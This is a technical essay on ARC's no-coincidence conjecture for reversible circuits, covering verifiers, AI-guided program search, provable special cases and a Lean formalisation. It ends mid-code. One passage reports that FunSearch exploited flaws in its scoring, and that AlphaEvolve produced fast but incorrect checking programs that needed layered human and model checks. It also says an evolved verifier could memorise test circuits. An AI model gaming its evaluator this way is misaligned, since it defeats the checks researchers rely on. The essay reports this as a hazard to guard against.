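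A loose verifier can also accept every circuit of the kind in the Alignment Research Center's example, which leaves its first n wires unchanged and scrambles the rest. A random gate leaves a given wire unchanged with probability 576/40,320 = 1/70, so all n² layers leave it unchanged with probability 70^(−n²). Even at n = 2, the chance that this happens to any of the six wires is about 2.5 × 10^(−7). V can therefore accept every circuit with at least one wire that no gate changes, and its error rate will barely change.

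These rules rely on V being allowed to accept up to 1% of random circuits. Within that limit, V could have 100,000 rules that each accept one random circuit in ten million. Neyman expects that as the limit shrinks, V will need more thorough checks that test whether a circuit is non-random in a way that could make P true.

Looser rules also make the sampling test more important. Under the weak version, the parity verifier cannot fail this test because it never accepts a circuit with a hit. A verifier with thousands of rules can fail the test, especially if the advice determines which pattern V looks for, since circuits matching any pattern that some advice string could name then count towards the 1%.

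### Letting AI systems write the verifier

AI-guided program search could automate these repairs. In this method, a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each new version, and the better ones go back to the model as starting points. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system of this kind. For ARC's conjecture, the program would be V. Each version that passes the sampling test and keeps to a time limit would be scored by the share of a collection of circuits with P that it accepts. A second search could evolve programs that print circuits with P, scoring them by how many of those circuits V fails to accept.

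FunSearch, an earlier system, became known for its work on the cap set problem, which is to find how many points one can choose from a grid with three positions in each direction without any three lying on a line. It produced a readable program rather than just a list of points. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that the researchers noticed a symmetry in one solution, then improved the search by restricting it to sets with that symmetry. A readable verifier could similarly help ARC see which kinds of structure cause P.

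AlphaEvolve improved the best known results on about a fifth of more than fifty open problems, according to *AgentDiscover* (2026). Its successors mostly change how the search is run. *LabBook* (2026) lists several that choose better starting programs or adapt the search strategy as they run, and AgentDiscover leaves the whole search to an autonomous agent. *The Little Scientist* (2026) reports that CodeEvolve, an open-source successor, matched or beat AlphaEvolve on five of nine problems.

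Automated search has had encouraging but narrow success in complexity theory. In *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025) used AlphaEvolve to find gadgets, small structures used to translate one problem into another. They used one gadget to prove that approximating the shortest travelling-salesman tour within a factor of 111/110 is NP-hard, improving on the previous bound of 117/116. They used another to improve the corresponding bound for dividing a network into four parts with as many edges as possible between them.

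Their third result, the closest to ARC's question, concerns short certificates that a random network has no large cut. A cut divides the vertices into two groups, and its size is the share of edges between them. For random networks in which every vertex has four edges, Nagda and colleagues show that the best bound an efficient algorithm can certify lies between 0.911 and 0.916, though the lower figure depends on an unproved conjecture. Their certificates must never be wrong and must succeed on almost every random network, whereas ARC's verifier may be wrong occasionally and must fail on almost every random circuit.

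For the lower figure, AlphaEvolve searched for a network together with a large cut in it. Such a pair can be checked quickly, even though finding the largest cut in a network takes exponential time. The same shortcut let the search reach a network with 163 vertices on a related problem about large sets of vertices with no edges between them, where earlier work had stopped at 12. The critic of a verifier V has no equally good shortcut. A short explanation of why a circuit has P would make that half of the check quick, but the proposer could also use it to repair V. There is no comparable way to show quickly that V rejects every advice string.

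Evolved verifiers also need careful supervision. Nagda and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to speed up the program that checked its gadgets, in some cases by a factor of 10,000. Their biggest difficulty was stopping it from producing fast but incorrect programs. They tested each version on varied problems and had a separate language model judge its correctness. Each check alone was too lenient, but human inspection found that the two together were enough. They then confirmed the final gadgets by brute force. *AI Finds A Way* notes that FunSearch also tried to exploit flaws in its scoring. An evolved V could score perfectly by memorising the test circuits, or by trying every input at the sizes tested. Neither would break any rule of the conjecture, so the evaluator should hold back circuits of larger sizes and new kinds.

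A search can fail even when candidates are easy to check. AlphaEvolve failed to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668-by-668 table of 1s and −1s whose rows are all perpendicular to one another. It also failed to find one of order 428, although mathematicians have known of one since 2005.

A finite gadget leads to a theorem about all sizes only because a human proof shows how to build arbitrarily large problems from it. Similarly, replacing wires 1 and 2 with parities turned the six-wire circuit into a family that defeats the case-splitting verifier at every n from 30 onwards. But that argument applies only to that verifier, and nobody has a way to turn a small circuit into a family that defeats every verifier.

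### What it means if a verifier survives

If the exact search finishes without finding a circuit, it proves that V is complete at that n, but a heuristic search that stops without finding one proves nothing. A 2026 follow-up on Ramsey numbers, also called *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, describes the same asymmetry. AlphaEvolve can raise a lower bound by constructing one suitable network, but lowering an upper bound requires showing that no such network exists.

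Proving completeness at small n gives little evidence of completeness at large n. The verifier that could split into n⁶ cases would have passed every test up to n = 9 before failing at n = 30. A fairer test would give V a much smaller limit, such as 2n cases, so that it could not try every input.

How the test circuits come to have P also matters. At n = 2, the exact search would mostly return circuits that have P by chance, and the proposer would learn nothing from them about large circuits. At larger sizes, the critic has to build circuits that have P. If V accepts all of 299 circuits from one of the critic's programs, the proposer can be 95% confident that V accepts at least 99% of what that program prints. But completeness requires V to accept every circuit with P, and every circuit the program prints has P for a reason that a person or a search built into it. The conjecture depends on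 circuits with P that were not built to have it, and this kind of test does not cover them at large n.

ARC does not expect a proof that any verifier works, so a long run without a counterexample would still be useful evidence that V does. That evidence would be strongest if V stayed short and unchanged while critics kept inventing new kinds of circuit. If V needed a new rule for each kind, its survival would show only that the proposer had been able to patch it for the circuits found so far.

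## Special cases that can be settled

Tests can only raise confidence in a verifier, but for some restricted kinds of circuit there are verifiers that provably work at every n.

### Circuits of XORs and negations

A NOT gate flips a bit, and a CNOT gate flips one bit when another is 1. In a circuit built only from these gates, every wire always carries the XOR of some of the input bits, possibly negated. Mathematicians call such a circuit affine over the two-element field, the number system containing only 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0.

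Let u be the 2n free input bits, with the other n set to zero. The last n output bits are then Nu + b, where N is a table of 0s and 1s with n rows and 2n columns, and b is a fixed string of n bits. A hit is a u that makes all of them zero. Since adding and subtracting are the same in this number system, the circuit has P exactly when the linear system

Nu = b

has no solution. Linear algebra guarantees that whenever such a system has no solution, some of its equations add up to 0 = 1. A string w of n bits can name those equations. It meets two conditions, wN = 0 and w·b = 1, and it is a complete proof of P.

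Take n = 3, so that wires 7, 8 and 9 start at 0. Six CNOT gates add wires 1 and 2 to wire 7, wires 2 and 3 to wire 8, and wires 1 and 3 to wire 9. A NOT gate then flips wire 9. For a hit, all three wires must end at 0:

- wire 7: u₁ + u₂ = 0;
- wire 8: u₂ + u₃ = 0;
- wire 9: u₁ + u₃ = 1.

Any two of these equations can be solved together, but adding all three gives 0 = 1, because each unknown appears twice, so the certificate is w = 111. Without the NOT gate, the last equation would be u₁ + u₃ = 0, and each of the 16 inputs with u₁ = u₂ = u₃ would be a hit.

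Without advice, V can compute N and b by following the circuit gate by gate, which takes about 6n⁴ bit operations for n³ gates, and then solve the system by Gaussian elimination. The certificate only saves time, because with it V can trace w back through the gates, as the parity verifier does with its sets of wires.

Affine circuits are extremely rare in ARC's distribution. Only one gate in 30 is affine, so at n = 20 all 8,000 gates are affine with probability 30^(−8,000), or about 10^(−11,817). A verifier that may make rare mistakes could simply accept every affine circuit. A fairer version of the conjecture for this class would draw the random circuits from the class too. For a uniformly random affine permutation, a given non-zero w satisfies wN = 0 with probability about 2^(−2n), and w·b = 1 half the time. There are about 2^n choices of w, so P holds with probability about

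2^n × 2^(−2n) × 1/2 = 2^(−(n+1)).

At n = 20 this is one in two million, which is rare enough for the 99% condition. But there are so many affine permutations on 60 wires that more than 2^3,600 of them have P. By the counting standard ARC applies to circuits in general, these permutations have P by chance, yet each has a 20-bit certificate. The certificates exist because linear systems are easy to analyse, and would exist even if Gowers's principle were false.

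### A few other gates

The method still works if the circuit contains a small number k of gates that are not affine. V considers every setting of the three input bits of each such gate, which gives at most 8^k cases. Within a case, the outputs of these gates are constants, so every wire is again an affine function of u. V adds the assumed settings to the system as extra equations and checks whether it has a solution. The circuit has P if the system has no solution in any case.

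Fixing two of a gate's three inputs is enough, because any function of the one remaining bit is affine. This reduces the number of cases to 4^k, and each case is a system of n + 2k equations in 2n unknowns. With n = 20 and ten non-affine gates, V solves about a million small systems instead of trying 2^40 inputs. If k grows no faster than a multiple of log n, the number of cases is polynomial in n and V needs no advice.

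Exact checking does not extend much further. Deciding P is coNP-hard even for circuits with only about √n non-affine gates, because one can take a satisfiability problem small enough to need only that many, apply ARC's reduction, and add unused inputs to reach the required n. Unless NP = coNP, some of these circuits satisfy P but have no short proof of it.

For ARC's distribution, V can again accept the whole class. A random circuit at n = 20 has about 7,733 non-affine gates and almost never has fewer than half that number. V therefore meets the conjecture's requirements on this class, even though P is hard to decide there. If the random circuits also came from the class, V could no longer accept all of it, and this argument does not show whether a suitable V would exist.

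### Narrow and shallow circuits

A narrow circuit has few wires compared with its number of gates. If a circuit on 3n wires has at least 2^n gates, V can run it on all 2^(2n) relevant inputs in time at most proportional to |C|³. This is polynomial in the circuit's size, so V needs no advice. ARC's circuits have only n³ gates, so they fall outside this case once n is large.

Shallow circuits are easy to check when each gate acts on three neighbouring wires in a line. V can sweep along the line from one end. At each step it lists the possible histories of two adjacent wires, where a history records a wire's value before the first layer and after every layer. It then tries every history for the next wire and keeps the combinations that agree with the gates. Histories of the last n wires must also start and end at 0. With d layers, there are at most 4^(d+1) pairs of histories, and the sweep takes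 roughly 3n × 8^(d+1) steps, or about two million for n = 20 and four layers. The method runs in polynomial time, without advice, as long as d grows no faster than log n.

But circuits this shallow don't mix their inputs. On a line, a change in one bit can spread by at most two wires per layer, so reaching the far end takes a depth proportional to the number of wires. Gay and colleagues show that, up to logarithmic factors, this depth is also enough for approximate k-wise independence when k is fixed. On a two-dimensional grid, a depth proportional to the square root of the number of wires is enough.

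When gates can join any three wires, a single layer is still easy, because V can check each gate separately. P holds if some gate sends every input allowed by the zeros at the start to an output forbidden by the zeros at the end. Roughly 16% of random gates do this, so at n = 20 about 97% of one-layer circuits have P. At any fixed depth d, nearly all circuits have P once n is large enough, because the expected number of surviving negated bits, (n/6) · (3/35)^d, grows in proportion to n. P then needs no special explanation. The original conjecture would also be false for these circuits, because V cannot accept nearly all of them and also reject 99%.

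Seven layers are already enough to make P hard to decide in the worst case. The reduction starts from a standard NP-complete form of satisfiability in which every clause has three literals and no variable appears more than four times. The last n wires serve as workspace:

- layers 1 and 2 copy each variable onto up to four workspace wires, so that each clause has its own copies;
- layers 3 to 5 set one further wire per clause to 1 if all three literals are false, using and then clearing a scratch wire;
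- layers 6 and 7 erase the copies.

The workspace is all zeros at the end exactly when every clause is true. A hit is therefore a satisfying assignment, and the circuit has P exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Checking for a hit already tests n bits at once, so the circuit does not have to combine the clauses into a single answer. This is why the reduction needs so few layers.

### Triangles in a random graph

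Before working on reversible circuits, ARC proved a no-coincidence theorem for a simpler problem, counting triangles in a random graph. The graph has three groups of n vertices, and each of the 3n² possible edges between different groups is present independently with probability p, proportional to n^(−1/2).

With p exactly n^(−1/2), the average number of triangles is n³p³ = n^1.5. The variance is about 4n^1.5, with n^1.5 from individual triangles and 3n^1.5 from pairs that share an edge. ARC treats a count of order n^(1.75+ε) as outrageous, for any fixed ε > 0. Such a count is about n^(1+ε) standard deviations above the mean. If triangle counts followed a normal distribution, the probability of such a count would be about e^(−n^(2+2ε)), up to a constant in the exponent, and we would expect no examples among all 2^(3n²) graphs.

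ARC's theorem provides, for each ε, a verifier that runs in time linear in the number of edges. For large enough n, every graph with an outrageous triangle count has advice of at most linear length that the verifier accepts. The probability that such advice exists for a random graph tends to zero. The linear time limit is essential because a verifier with polynomial time could count the triangles itself.

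The theorem has a short proof in which V needs very little advice. If a graph has n^(1.75+ε) triangles, some vertex in the first group belongs to at least n^(0.75+ε) of them. The advice names that vertex. V marks the vertex's neighbours, goes through the list of edges once, and counts those that join two marked vertices, since each one completes a triangle. V accepts if the count is above n^0.75. In a random graph, a vertex belongs to about n^0.5 triangles on average, and the probability that any of the n vertices exceeds V's threshold tends to zero as n grows.

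For example, a random graph with n = 10,000 has about three million edges and one million triangles, with a standard deviation of 2,000. If the triangle count were outrageous, around ten million, some vertex would belong to at least 1,000 triangles, compared with an average of 100. Identifying that vertex takes 14 bits of advice.

This argument works for any count of order n^(1.5+ε), well below the outrageous range. As with affine circuits, the explanation does not depend on the coincidence being too unlikely to occur by chance.

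One reader of ARC's write-up objected that V hardly needs advice for triangles. If some vertex has far more neighbours than expected, V can accept at once. Otherwise each vertex has about √n neighbours in each of the other groups, up to a logarithmic factor, and V can check every pair of them for an edge. This takes about n² steps in total, up to logarithmic factors. The graph has about 3n^1.5 edges, so the advice reduces the number of steps by a factor of roughly √n.

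If V can make random choices, it doesn't need advice, even when limited to linear time. Suppose no vertex has more than 2√n neighbours in either of the other groups. Each vertex then belongs to at most 4n triangles, so an outrageous total of triangles must be spread over many vertices. At least n^(0.75+ε)/8 of the n vertices in the first group must belong to at least half the average number of triangles. Testing somewhat more than n^0.25 random vertices will almost certainly find one of these, and each test takes at most about 4n steps. The whole search takes around n^1.25 steps, fewer than it takes to read the graph.

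The same reader tried to restore a role for advice by letting the verifier read only a few bits of a long proof, but gave up the idea because P is not the type of problem where a prover can list examples as evidence. A prover can show an excess of triangles by listing them, as with a yes-answer to an NP problem. But P is the property that none of the 2^(2n) inputs is a hit, so there is nothing comparable to list.

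### Polygons and permanents

Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended ARC's theorem to polygons. Their graph has k groups of n vertices arranged in a cycle, with kn² possible edges between neighbouring groups, and the question is how many k-sided polygons go once around the cycle. ARC's hint for the proof is to write this number as a trace. Let Aᵢ be the matrix with a 1 for each edge between group i and the next group, and a 0 elsewhere. The number of polygons is the trace of the product A₁A₂…A_k, which is the sum of its diagonal entries.

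The hint leads to a different kind of advice. Subtract p from every entry of Aᵢ to get a matrix Bᵢ, which describes how the edges depart from their average density. The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For random graphs with p = n^(−1/2), the norm of each Bᵢ is close to 2n^0.25. If all three norms in the triangle problem are below 3n^0.25, expanding the product shows that the number of triangles is at most about

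n × (3n^0.25)³ = 27n^1.75.

If the count is larger, at least one Bᵢ must have an abnormal norm. The bound has the same exponent as ARC's threshold, 1.75. The advice can be two vectors that show the norm is abnormal, and V can check them in one pass through the edges. Random graphs almost never have such vectors.

Vaintrob and Bhatt also extended the theorem to permanents. The permanent of an n-by-n matrix is the sum of the products of n entries, over all ways of choosing one entry from each row and column. It is the determinant without the minus signs, but much harder to compute. The problem is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem.

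The absolute value of a permanent is at most the n-th power of the matrix's norm. A random matrix of 1s and −1s has norm close to 2√n, so a permanent above (3√n)^n proves that the norm is abnormally large. The advice can again be two vectors, which let V verify the large norm without computing the permanent.

ARC concluded that neither setting was rich enough to produce an interesting no-coincidence principle. The permanent shows that a quantity can be hard to compute even though its surprising values are easy to explain, because a matrix with an enormous permanent always has an unusually large norm, which is easy to check. For reversible circuits, no one knows of a comparable quantity that is abnormal whenever P holds and normal for most random circuits. Finding one that is easy to check, perhaps with advice, would prove the conjecture.

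ARC later returned to permanents with a different aim, to match random sampling without drawing any samples. *Competing with sampling* (2025) reports one algorithm that estimates the permanent of a random matrix of 1s and −1s, and another that estimates the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random formula. Its algorithm for a related geometric problem adds one constraint at a time and keeps only the best low-degree polynomial approximation to the result. These algorithms take no advice, because a random instance has no special structure to describe. Their error is averaged over random instances, so they may fail on the rare matrix with an enormous permanent, which is the case Vaintrob and Bhatt's theorem covers.

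Easy cases have been most useful for finding faults in definitions. After its attempt with single-output circuits, the Alignment Research Center considered circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits, and asked for an explanation whenever a circuit never outputs all zeros. Sampling can't establish this property, because the inputs that produce all zeros may be too rare to find. But the property would still be unsurprising, as in the first attempt. The one-layer reversible circuits have the same fault. Where V can decide P exactly, the conjecture can fail only because P is too common or the random distribution is badly chosen. A success there is little evidence that the conjecture holds for circuits where P is hard to decide and V must rely on a plausible argument.

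### Random neural networks

Dunbar and Aaronson wanted a version of the conjecture closer to the systems ARC hopes to explain. They needed random neural networks that behave like random functions, so that different inputs give nearly independent outputs. Whether a network behaves this way depends on its activation function, the non-linear function that each neuron applies to its weighted sum of inputs.

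They follow the correlation k between a network's values on two different inputs from one layer to the next. For very wide networks with suitably scaled Gaussian weights, the next layer's correlation is a polynomial or power series in k:

c₀ + c₁k + c₂k² + …

The coefficients are nonnegative and sum to 1. The constant term c₀ is the square of the activation function's mean divided by the mean of its square, both taken over a standard normal input. If the mean is not zero, the correlation settles at a positive value. If the mean is zero and the function is non-linear, the correlation shrinks exponentially with depth, except for inputs that are multiples of each other.

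The activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has c₀ = 1/π. Two uncorrelated inputs therefore have a correlation of about 0.32 after one layer, and the correlation approaches 1 as layers are added. Subtracting 1/√(2π), about 0.4, from ReLU's output makes its mean zero, so small correlations shrink by about 27% per layer. Tanh, an S-shaped function symmetric about zero, needs no adjustment.

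Dunbar and Aaronson's conjecture uses tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs, layers of width n, and depth proportional to log n. The property P is that none of the 2^n input strings of 1s and −1s makes every output negative. The verifier must meet the same requirements as in ARC's version. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true.

As stated, though, P is not rare. Each output is negative with probability 1/2, so an input makes all n outputs negative with probability 2^(−n). There are 2^n inputs, so if the outputs behave independently, the arithmetic is the same as for ARC's circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged, and a network has P with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V cannot accept 37% of random networks and also reject 99% of them. The outputs do have one exact dependence. Because tanh is symmetric and the networks have no bias terms, reversing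 the sign of every input reverses the sign of every output. The inputs therefore form 2^(n−1) opposite pairs, each with probability 2^(1−n) of containing an input that makes all outputs negative, so the probability that a network has P is still about 1/e.

The definition is easily repaired by restricting P to the first n/2 outputs. There are then 2^(n/2) all-negative cases on average, and the independent model gives P a probability of about e^(−2^(n/2)). Proving that P is this rare, or even that it holds for less than 1% of networks, is harder than for reversible circuits. Dunbar and Aaronson show only that the dependence between outputs is polynomially small in the width, while for reversible circuits it is exponentially small. An error of 1/n is far too large to control events with probability 2^(−n/2).

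Simulation could test the 37% estimate immediately. At n = 20 there are about a million inputs, so a program could draw 1,000 networks, run each on every input, and check whether about 370 have P. At n = 30, running one ten-layer network on every input takes about 10^13 multiplications, or around an hour on one processor core.

Beyond that, an experimenter could use neural network verification tools, which either find an input with a forbidden output or prove that there is none. Many combine a solver with bounds on each neuron's possible values. These tools could decide P for single networks, but they would face the same difficulty as SAT solvers on well-mixed circuits. Bounds that cover many inputs become loose after several layers of random weights, so the tool has to split the inputs into more and more cases. Tanh adds another complication, because tools built for ReLU rely on ReLU having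 two straight pieces.

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) own methods for random networks estimate averages. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with about as much computation as N samples require, ARC's algorithm can sometimes estimate a probability 100 times smaller than 1/N with a relative error below 30%. With the computation needed for a million samples, it can therefore sometimes estimate probabilities of about 10^(−8). In a network with 256 outputs, the width of ARC's test networks, the probability that all outputs are negative is about 10^(−77) under the independent model. Even an accurate estimate of that probability would not rule out a single input that makes them all negative. The method also depends on the weights being random. For trained networks, ARC suspects that the estimator will need advice about which departures from the random pattern to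 track, and that this advice can be updated after each training step.

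## Writing the conjecture in Lean

Lean can check proofs about these circuits only after someone has written the definitions and the statement in Lean. Most of the conjecture translates easily, because circuits, hits and random circuits are finite objects, and Mathlib, Lean's main library of formal mathematics, already contains permutations and finite sets. "Polynomial-time verifier" is hard to translate because a Lean function does not record how many steps it takes.

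### Circuits and hits

In the definitions below, a string of m bits is a function that assigns true or false to each position from 0 to m − 1. A gate is a permutation of the three-bit strings. A step is a gate and the three wires it acts on, and a circuit is a list of steps.

```lean
abbrev Bits (m : ℕ) := Fin m → Bool
abbrev Gate := Equiv.Perm (Bits 3)

structure Step (m : ℕ) where
  gate  : Gate
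  wires : Fin 3 ↪ Fin m

abbrev Circuit (m : ℕ) := List (Step m)
```

`Equiv.Perm` is Mathlib's name for the permutations of a set, so every gate is automatically a bijection. The hooked arrow ↪ requires the three wires to be different.

A circuit runs its steps in order, and each step reads its three wires, applies the gate and writes the results back.

```lean
def Step.run {m : ℕ} (g : Step m) (x : Bits m) : Bits m := fun w =>
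  let y := g.gate (fun i => x (g.wires i))
  if w = g.wires 0 then y 0
  else if w = g.wires 1 then y 1
  else if w = g.wires 2 then y 2
  else x w

def run {m : ℕ} (C : Circuit m) (x : Bits m) : Bits m :=
  List.foldl (fun s g => Step.run g s) x C
```

Property P takes two more definitions.

```lean
def EndsInZeros (n : ℕ) (x : Bits (3*n)) : Prop :=
  ∀ i : Fin (3*n), 2*n ≤ i.val → x i = false

def P (n : ℕ) (C : Circuit (3*n)) : Prop :=
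  ∀ x, EndsInZeros n x → ¬ EndsInZeros n (run C x)
```

Lean numbers the wires from 0, so the last n of them are 2n to 3n − 1. Writing < instead of ≤ in the lower bound would leave out wire 2n. At n = 1, no wire would have to be zero, so every input would be a hit and no gate would have P. A good way to catch such mistakes is to prove known results for small n, such as that exactly 576 of the 40,320 gates have P at n = 1.

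Every "for all" in P ranges over a finite set, so Lean can derive a program that decides P for any given circuit. The command `decide` runs that program inside Lean's kernel. With this definition, the program goes through all 2^(3n) strings, which is 64 at n = 2, 512 at n = 3 and about 10^18 at n = 20.

### Random circuits as a count

The soundness condition only compares the sizes of two finite sets, so it needs no probability theory. One draw from ARC's distribution consists of n² layers, each with n gates and an ordering of the wires.

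```lean
abbrev Draw (n : ℕ) :=
  Fin (n^2) → Equiv.Perm (Fin (3*n)) × (Fin n → Gate)
```

In each layer, the first gate acts on the first three wires in the ordering, the second gate on the next three, and so on. Different draws can describe the same layer, because a layer stays the same if its gates are reordered, or if a gate's wires are reordered and its table changes to match. Every layer has n! · 6^n descriptions, so counting draws gives each layer equal weight. At n = 2, dividing the 720 orderings of six wires by 72 gives the 10 ways to split them into two groups of three.

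Let A be the set of circuits that V accepts with at least one permitted advice string, and let `toCircuit` turn a draw into a list of steps. The original soundness condition is then:

```lean
def Sound (A : ∀ n, Circuit (3*n) → Prop) (n : ℕ) : Prop :=
  100 * Nat.card {d : Draw n // A n (toCircuit d)}
    ≤ Nat.card (Draw n)
```

For the weak version, both counts include only draws whose circuit lacks P.

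The definition multiplies by 100 because division of whole numbers in Lean rounds down. If the condition were "accepted / total ≤ 1 / 100", the right side would be 0, and so would the left unless V accepted every circuit. A verifier that rejected only circuits whose gates all do nothing would meet this condition and would also be complete, because the circuits it rejects have hits. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes Google DeepMind's public collection of open problems in Lean, reports 291 corrected statements. In 103 of them, the writer had overlooked how Lean represents some object or operation.

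### The verifier as an NP problem

The conjecture depends on V only through A, the set of circuits V accepts with some advice string of polynomial length. The sets that polynomial-time verifiers can define this way are exactly the NP problems. The conjecture is therefore that some NP problem contains every circuit with property P but at most 1% of random circuits.

```lean
def Conjecture : Prop :=
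  ∃ A : ∀ n, Circuit (3*n) → Prop, InNP A ∧
    (∀ n C, P n C → A n C) ∧
    (∃ N, ∀ n ≥ N, Sound A n)
```

Everything difficult is now in `InNP`, which we can spell out as follows:

```lean
def InNP (A : ∀ n, Circuit (3*n) → Prop) : Prop :=
  ∃ (V : List Bool → List Bool → Bool) (q : Polynomial ℕ),
    PolyTime V ∧ ∀ n C, A n C ↔ ∃ a : List Bool,
      a.length ≤ q.eval (code C).length ∧ V (code C) a = true
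```

The function `code` writes a circuit as a string of bits. At n = 20, one simple encoding uses 24 bits for a gate's table and six for each of its three wire numbers, or 42 bits per gate. A circuit of 8,000 gates then takes 336,000 bits. `PolyTime` has to come from a formal model of computation.

Mathlib has such a model. Its *Computable functions* defines polynomial-time computability for a kind of Turing machine and measures running time by how often the machine's step function runs. According to TCSlib's *Computable functions*, a copy of the same documentation, a user must supply a machine, its input and output alphabets, a polynomial, and a proof that the machine gives the right output within the time the polynomial allows. TCSlib is a library for theoretical computer science with its own catalogue of machines, circuits and formulas. CSLib, a newer project meant to do for computer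 science what Mathlib does for mathematics, also has Turing machines, including those in *Single-Tape Turing Machines*. But Senellart and Gnatenko (2026), in *Descriptive Complexity in Lean*, found that neither Mathlib nor CSLib defines any complexity classes.

Complexitylib, a separate Lean library, defines P, NP and many other classes through Turing machines with several tapes. It also contains proofs of the Cook–Levin theorem, which establishes that satisfiability is NP-complete, and of the much harder PCP theorem. Its version of P is proved to match CSLib's notion of polynomial time exactly, so a statement written with one library would carry over to the other. The library has ordinary Boolean circuits but lists no reversible ones, which the definitions above would add.

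Formal proofs about machines are long. Yannick Forster and colleagues wrote about 19,000 lines on Turing machines in the proof assistant Rocq and concluded that the model was "inherently infeasible" for formalising complexity theory. Senellart and Gnatenko compared the amount of code needed to prove the Cook–Levin theorem, excluding general-purpose libraries. The proof takes about 44,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle, 30,000 in Complexitylib and 20,000 in Rocq. It takes only 6,300 in their own Lean library because that library defines NP through logic.

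Their definition uses Fagin's theorem of 1974. A problem is in NP exactly when a sentence of the form "there are relations R₁, …, R_k such that …" describes its yes-instances, where the rest of the sentence refers only to individual elements and those relations. The relations serve as the advice string. If a circuit has 60 wires and 8,000 gates, a relation between pairs of these objects is a table of 8,060² bits, or about 65 million. For any fixed sentence, the tables have polynomial size and checking them takes polynomial time, so the definition doesn't need to specify a machine, a time bound or a limit on advice.

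With this definition, `InNP A` means that some sentence of Fagin's form is true of exactly the circuits in A. The description of a circuit should include the numbering of its wires and the order of its gates. Otherwise, the sentence must have the same truth value for circuits that differ only in their labels, a restriction that does not apply to ARC's verifier.

However, the logical approach has no measure of running time, so it cannot express ARC's stronger suspicion that nearly linear advice is enough. The library also relies on the textbook proof, rather than a Lean proof, that its definitions of classes such as NP agree with the usual ones for problems written as strings.

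### Choices that change the meaning

Small changes to these definitions can turn an open problem into a triviality.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| V may be any Lean function, with no time limit | Weak version true: V tries every input |
| Advice may have any length | Weak version true: a string of 4^n zeros gives V time to try every input |
| The polynomial q may depend on the circuit | Weak version true for the same reason |
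| Any encoding of circuits is allowed | Weak version true: the code can include a bit recording whether P holds |
| Completeness covers only circuits with n layers, while random circuits have n² | True for large n: V counts the layers |
| Soundness counts permutations instead of circuits | True for large n: V accepts everything, since almost no permutation has a circuit this small |
| The original version must hold for every n | False, because it fails at n = 1 |
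| No random circuit without P may be accepted | Equivalent to NP = coNP |

The encoding is the easiest of these to overlook. Mathlib requires only that decoding a string recovers the original object, so an encoding could attach the answer to the string and still qualify. Senellart and Gnatenko point out that even in a machine model, nobody measures the computation needed to write a graph or formula as a string before the machine starts. The formal statement therefore has to fix one plain encoding.

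*Formal Conjectures* records a correction similar to the one needed at n = 1. One of Ben Green's open problems implicitly concerned sufficiently large N, but the first Lean version covered every N ≥ 1. The corrected version uses Mathlib's notation for "eventually". For the weak version of ARC's conjecture, the choice between every n and sufficiently large n makes no difference, because V can handle small n by brute force.

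The earlier bound on the share of circuits that satisfy P does not quite extend to the n² layers ARC uses, so it does not settle whether the original and weak versions agree for large n. A formaliser could avoid the question by stating the weak version, or could make the depth a parameter.

Completeness can be required for all circuits or only for those with the same shape as the random ones, and the two versions are equivalent. Suppose V works for circuits with n² layers of n gates. Given any other circuit with s gates, a new verifier adds unused wires until n is at least √s, keeping two free wires for every wire that must start at zero. It then puts each gate in its own layer and fills the empty places with gates that do nothing. The added wires never change, so the larger circuit has P exactly when the original does, and the new verifier can run V on it. Random circuits already have the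 right shape, so soundness is unaffected. But this padding can turn a circuit with s gates into one with about s^1.5, so the choice of version could matter for the conjecture with nearly linear advice.

The distribution needs equal care, because no circuit has P if the only gates are Toffoli gates, and nearly all large circuits have P if the depth is small and fixed. The safest approach is to write ARC's distribution exactly as its footnote gives it and to prove that `Draw n` has ((3n)! · (8!)^n)^(n²) members.

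### What could be proved now

Several results about the conjecture can feasibly be formalized in Lean. The easiest is the affine case, which needs no machine model. The first step is to prove, one gate at a time, that a circuit of XORs and negations computes an affine function. The second is to prove that a linear system over the two-element field has no solution exactly when some of its equations add up to 0 = 1, which is standard linear algebra. Proving that the check runs in polynomial time would take more work.

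The next theorem is that NP = coNP implies the weak version. The main step in Senellart and Gnatenko's library is to show that P is in coNP by expressing it as one logical sentence. This sentence holds exactly when every assignment of a bit to each wire at each stage either violates some gate or gives one of the last n wires a 1 at the start or the end. If NP = coNP, A can then be exactly the set of circuits that satisfy P.

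In the coNP-hardness reduction, the proof that ARC's C′ has P exactly when C is unsatisfiable takes only a few lines if the circuits are treated as functions, and Lean would have rejected the misprinted footnote. Building C′ from three-bit gates and proving that every scratch wire returns to zero is more laborious. The seven-layer construction is a good starting point because it uses a small, fixed group of gates for each variable and clause. Senellart and Gnatenko have proved 73 completeness results, with a median of 869 lines of dedicated code per problem. Their reductions build the new object from labelled copies of the old one, so three labels give ARC's three equal blocks of wires.

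**Triangle counting** is harder to formalize than its short proof suggests. The completeness half is an averaging argument. The soundness half must show that a random graph is unlikely to have any vertex in more than n^0.75 triangles. The number of triangles at one vertex has variance about 3n^0.5, so Chebyshev's inequality bounds the chance of exceeding the threshold by about 3/n. Summing over all n vertices gives a bound of about 3, which is useless because a probability is never more than 1. A formal proof therefore needs a sharper inequality, such as one based on fourth moments. ARC's theorem also requires a linear-time verifier, and whether a verifier runs in linear time depends on the machine. A Turing machine cannot jump directly to a vertex's entry in a table, so the formal statement should use a machine that can.

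The last step is to show that P is rare. If the circuits are exactly pairwise independent, the bound of 2^(−n) follows from a short variance calculation, and Lean could check that implication now. Removing the independence assumption would require formalising He and O'Donnell's bound on the spectral gap and the argument that extends it from one gate to a whole layer.

### Checking a solver's proof for one circuit

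Lean can also establish that one particular circuit has P, even when the circuit is too large for `decide`. The method uses a SAT solver's unsatisfiability proof and a theorem of this form, which somebody proves once:

```lean
theorem check_sound (n : ℕ) (C : Circuit (3*n)) (r : Refutation)
    (h : check (toCNF C) r = true) : P n C
```

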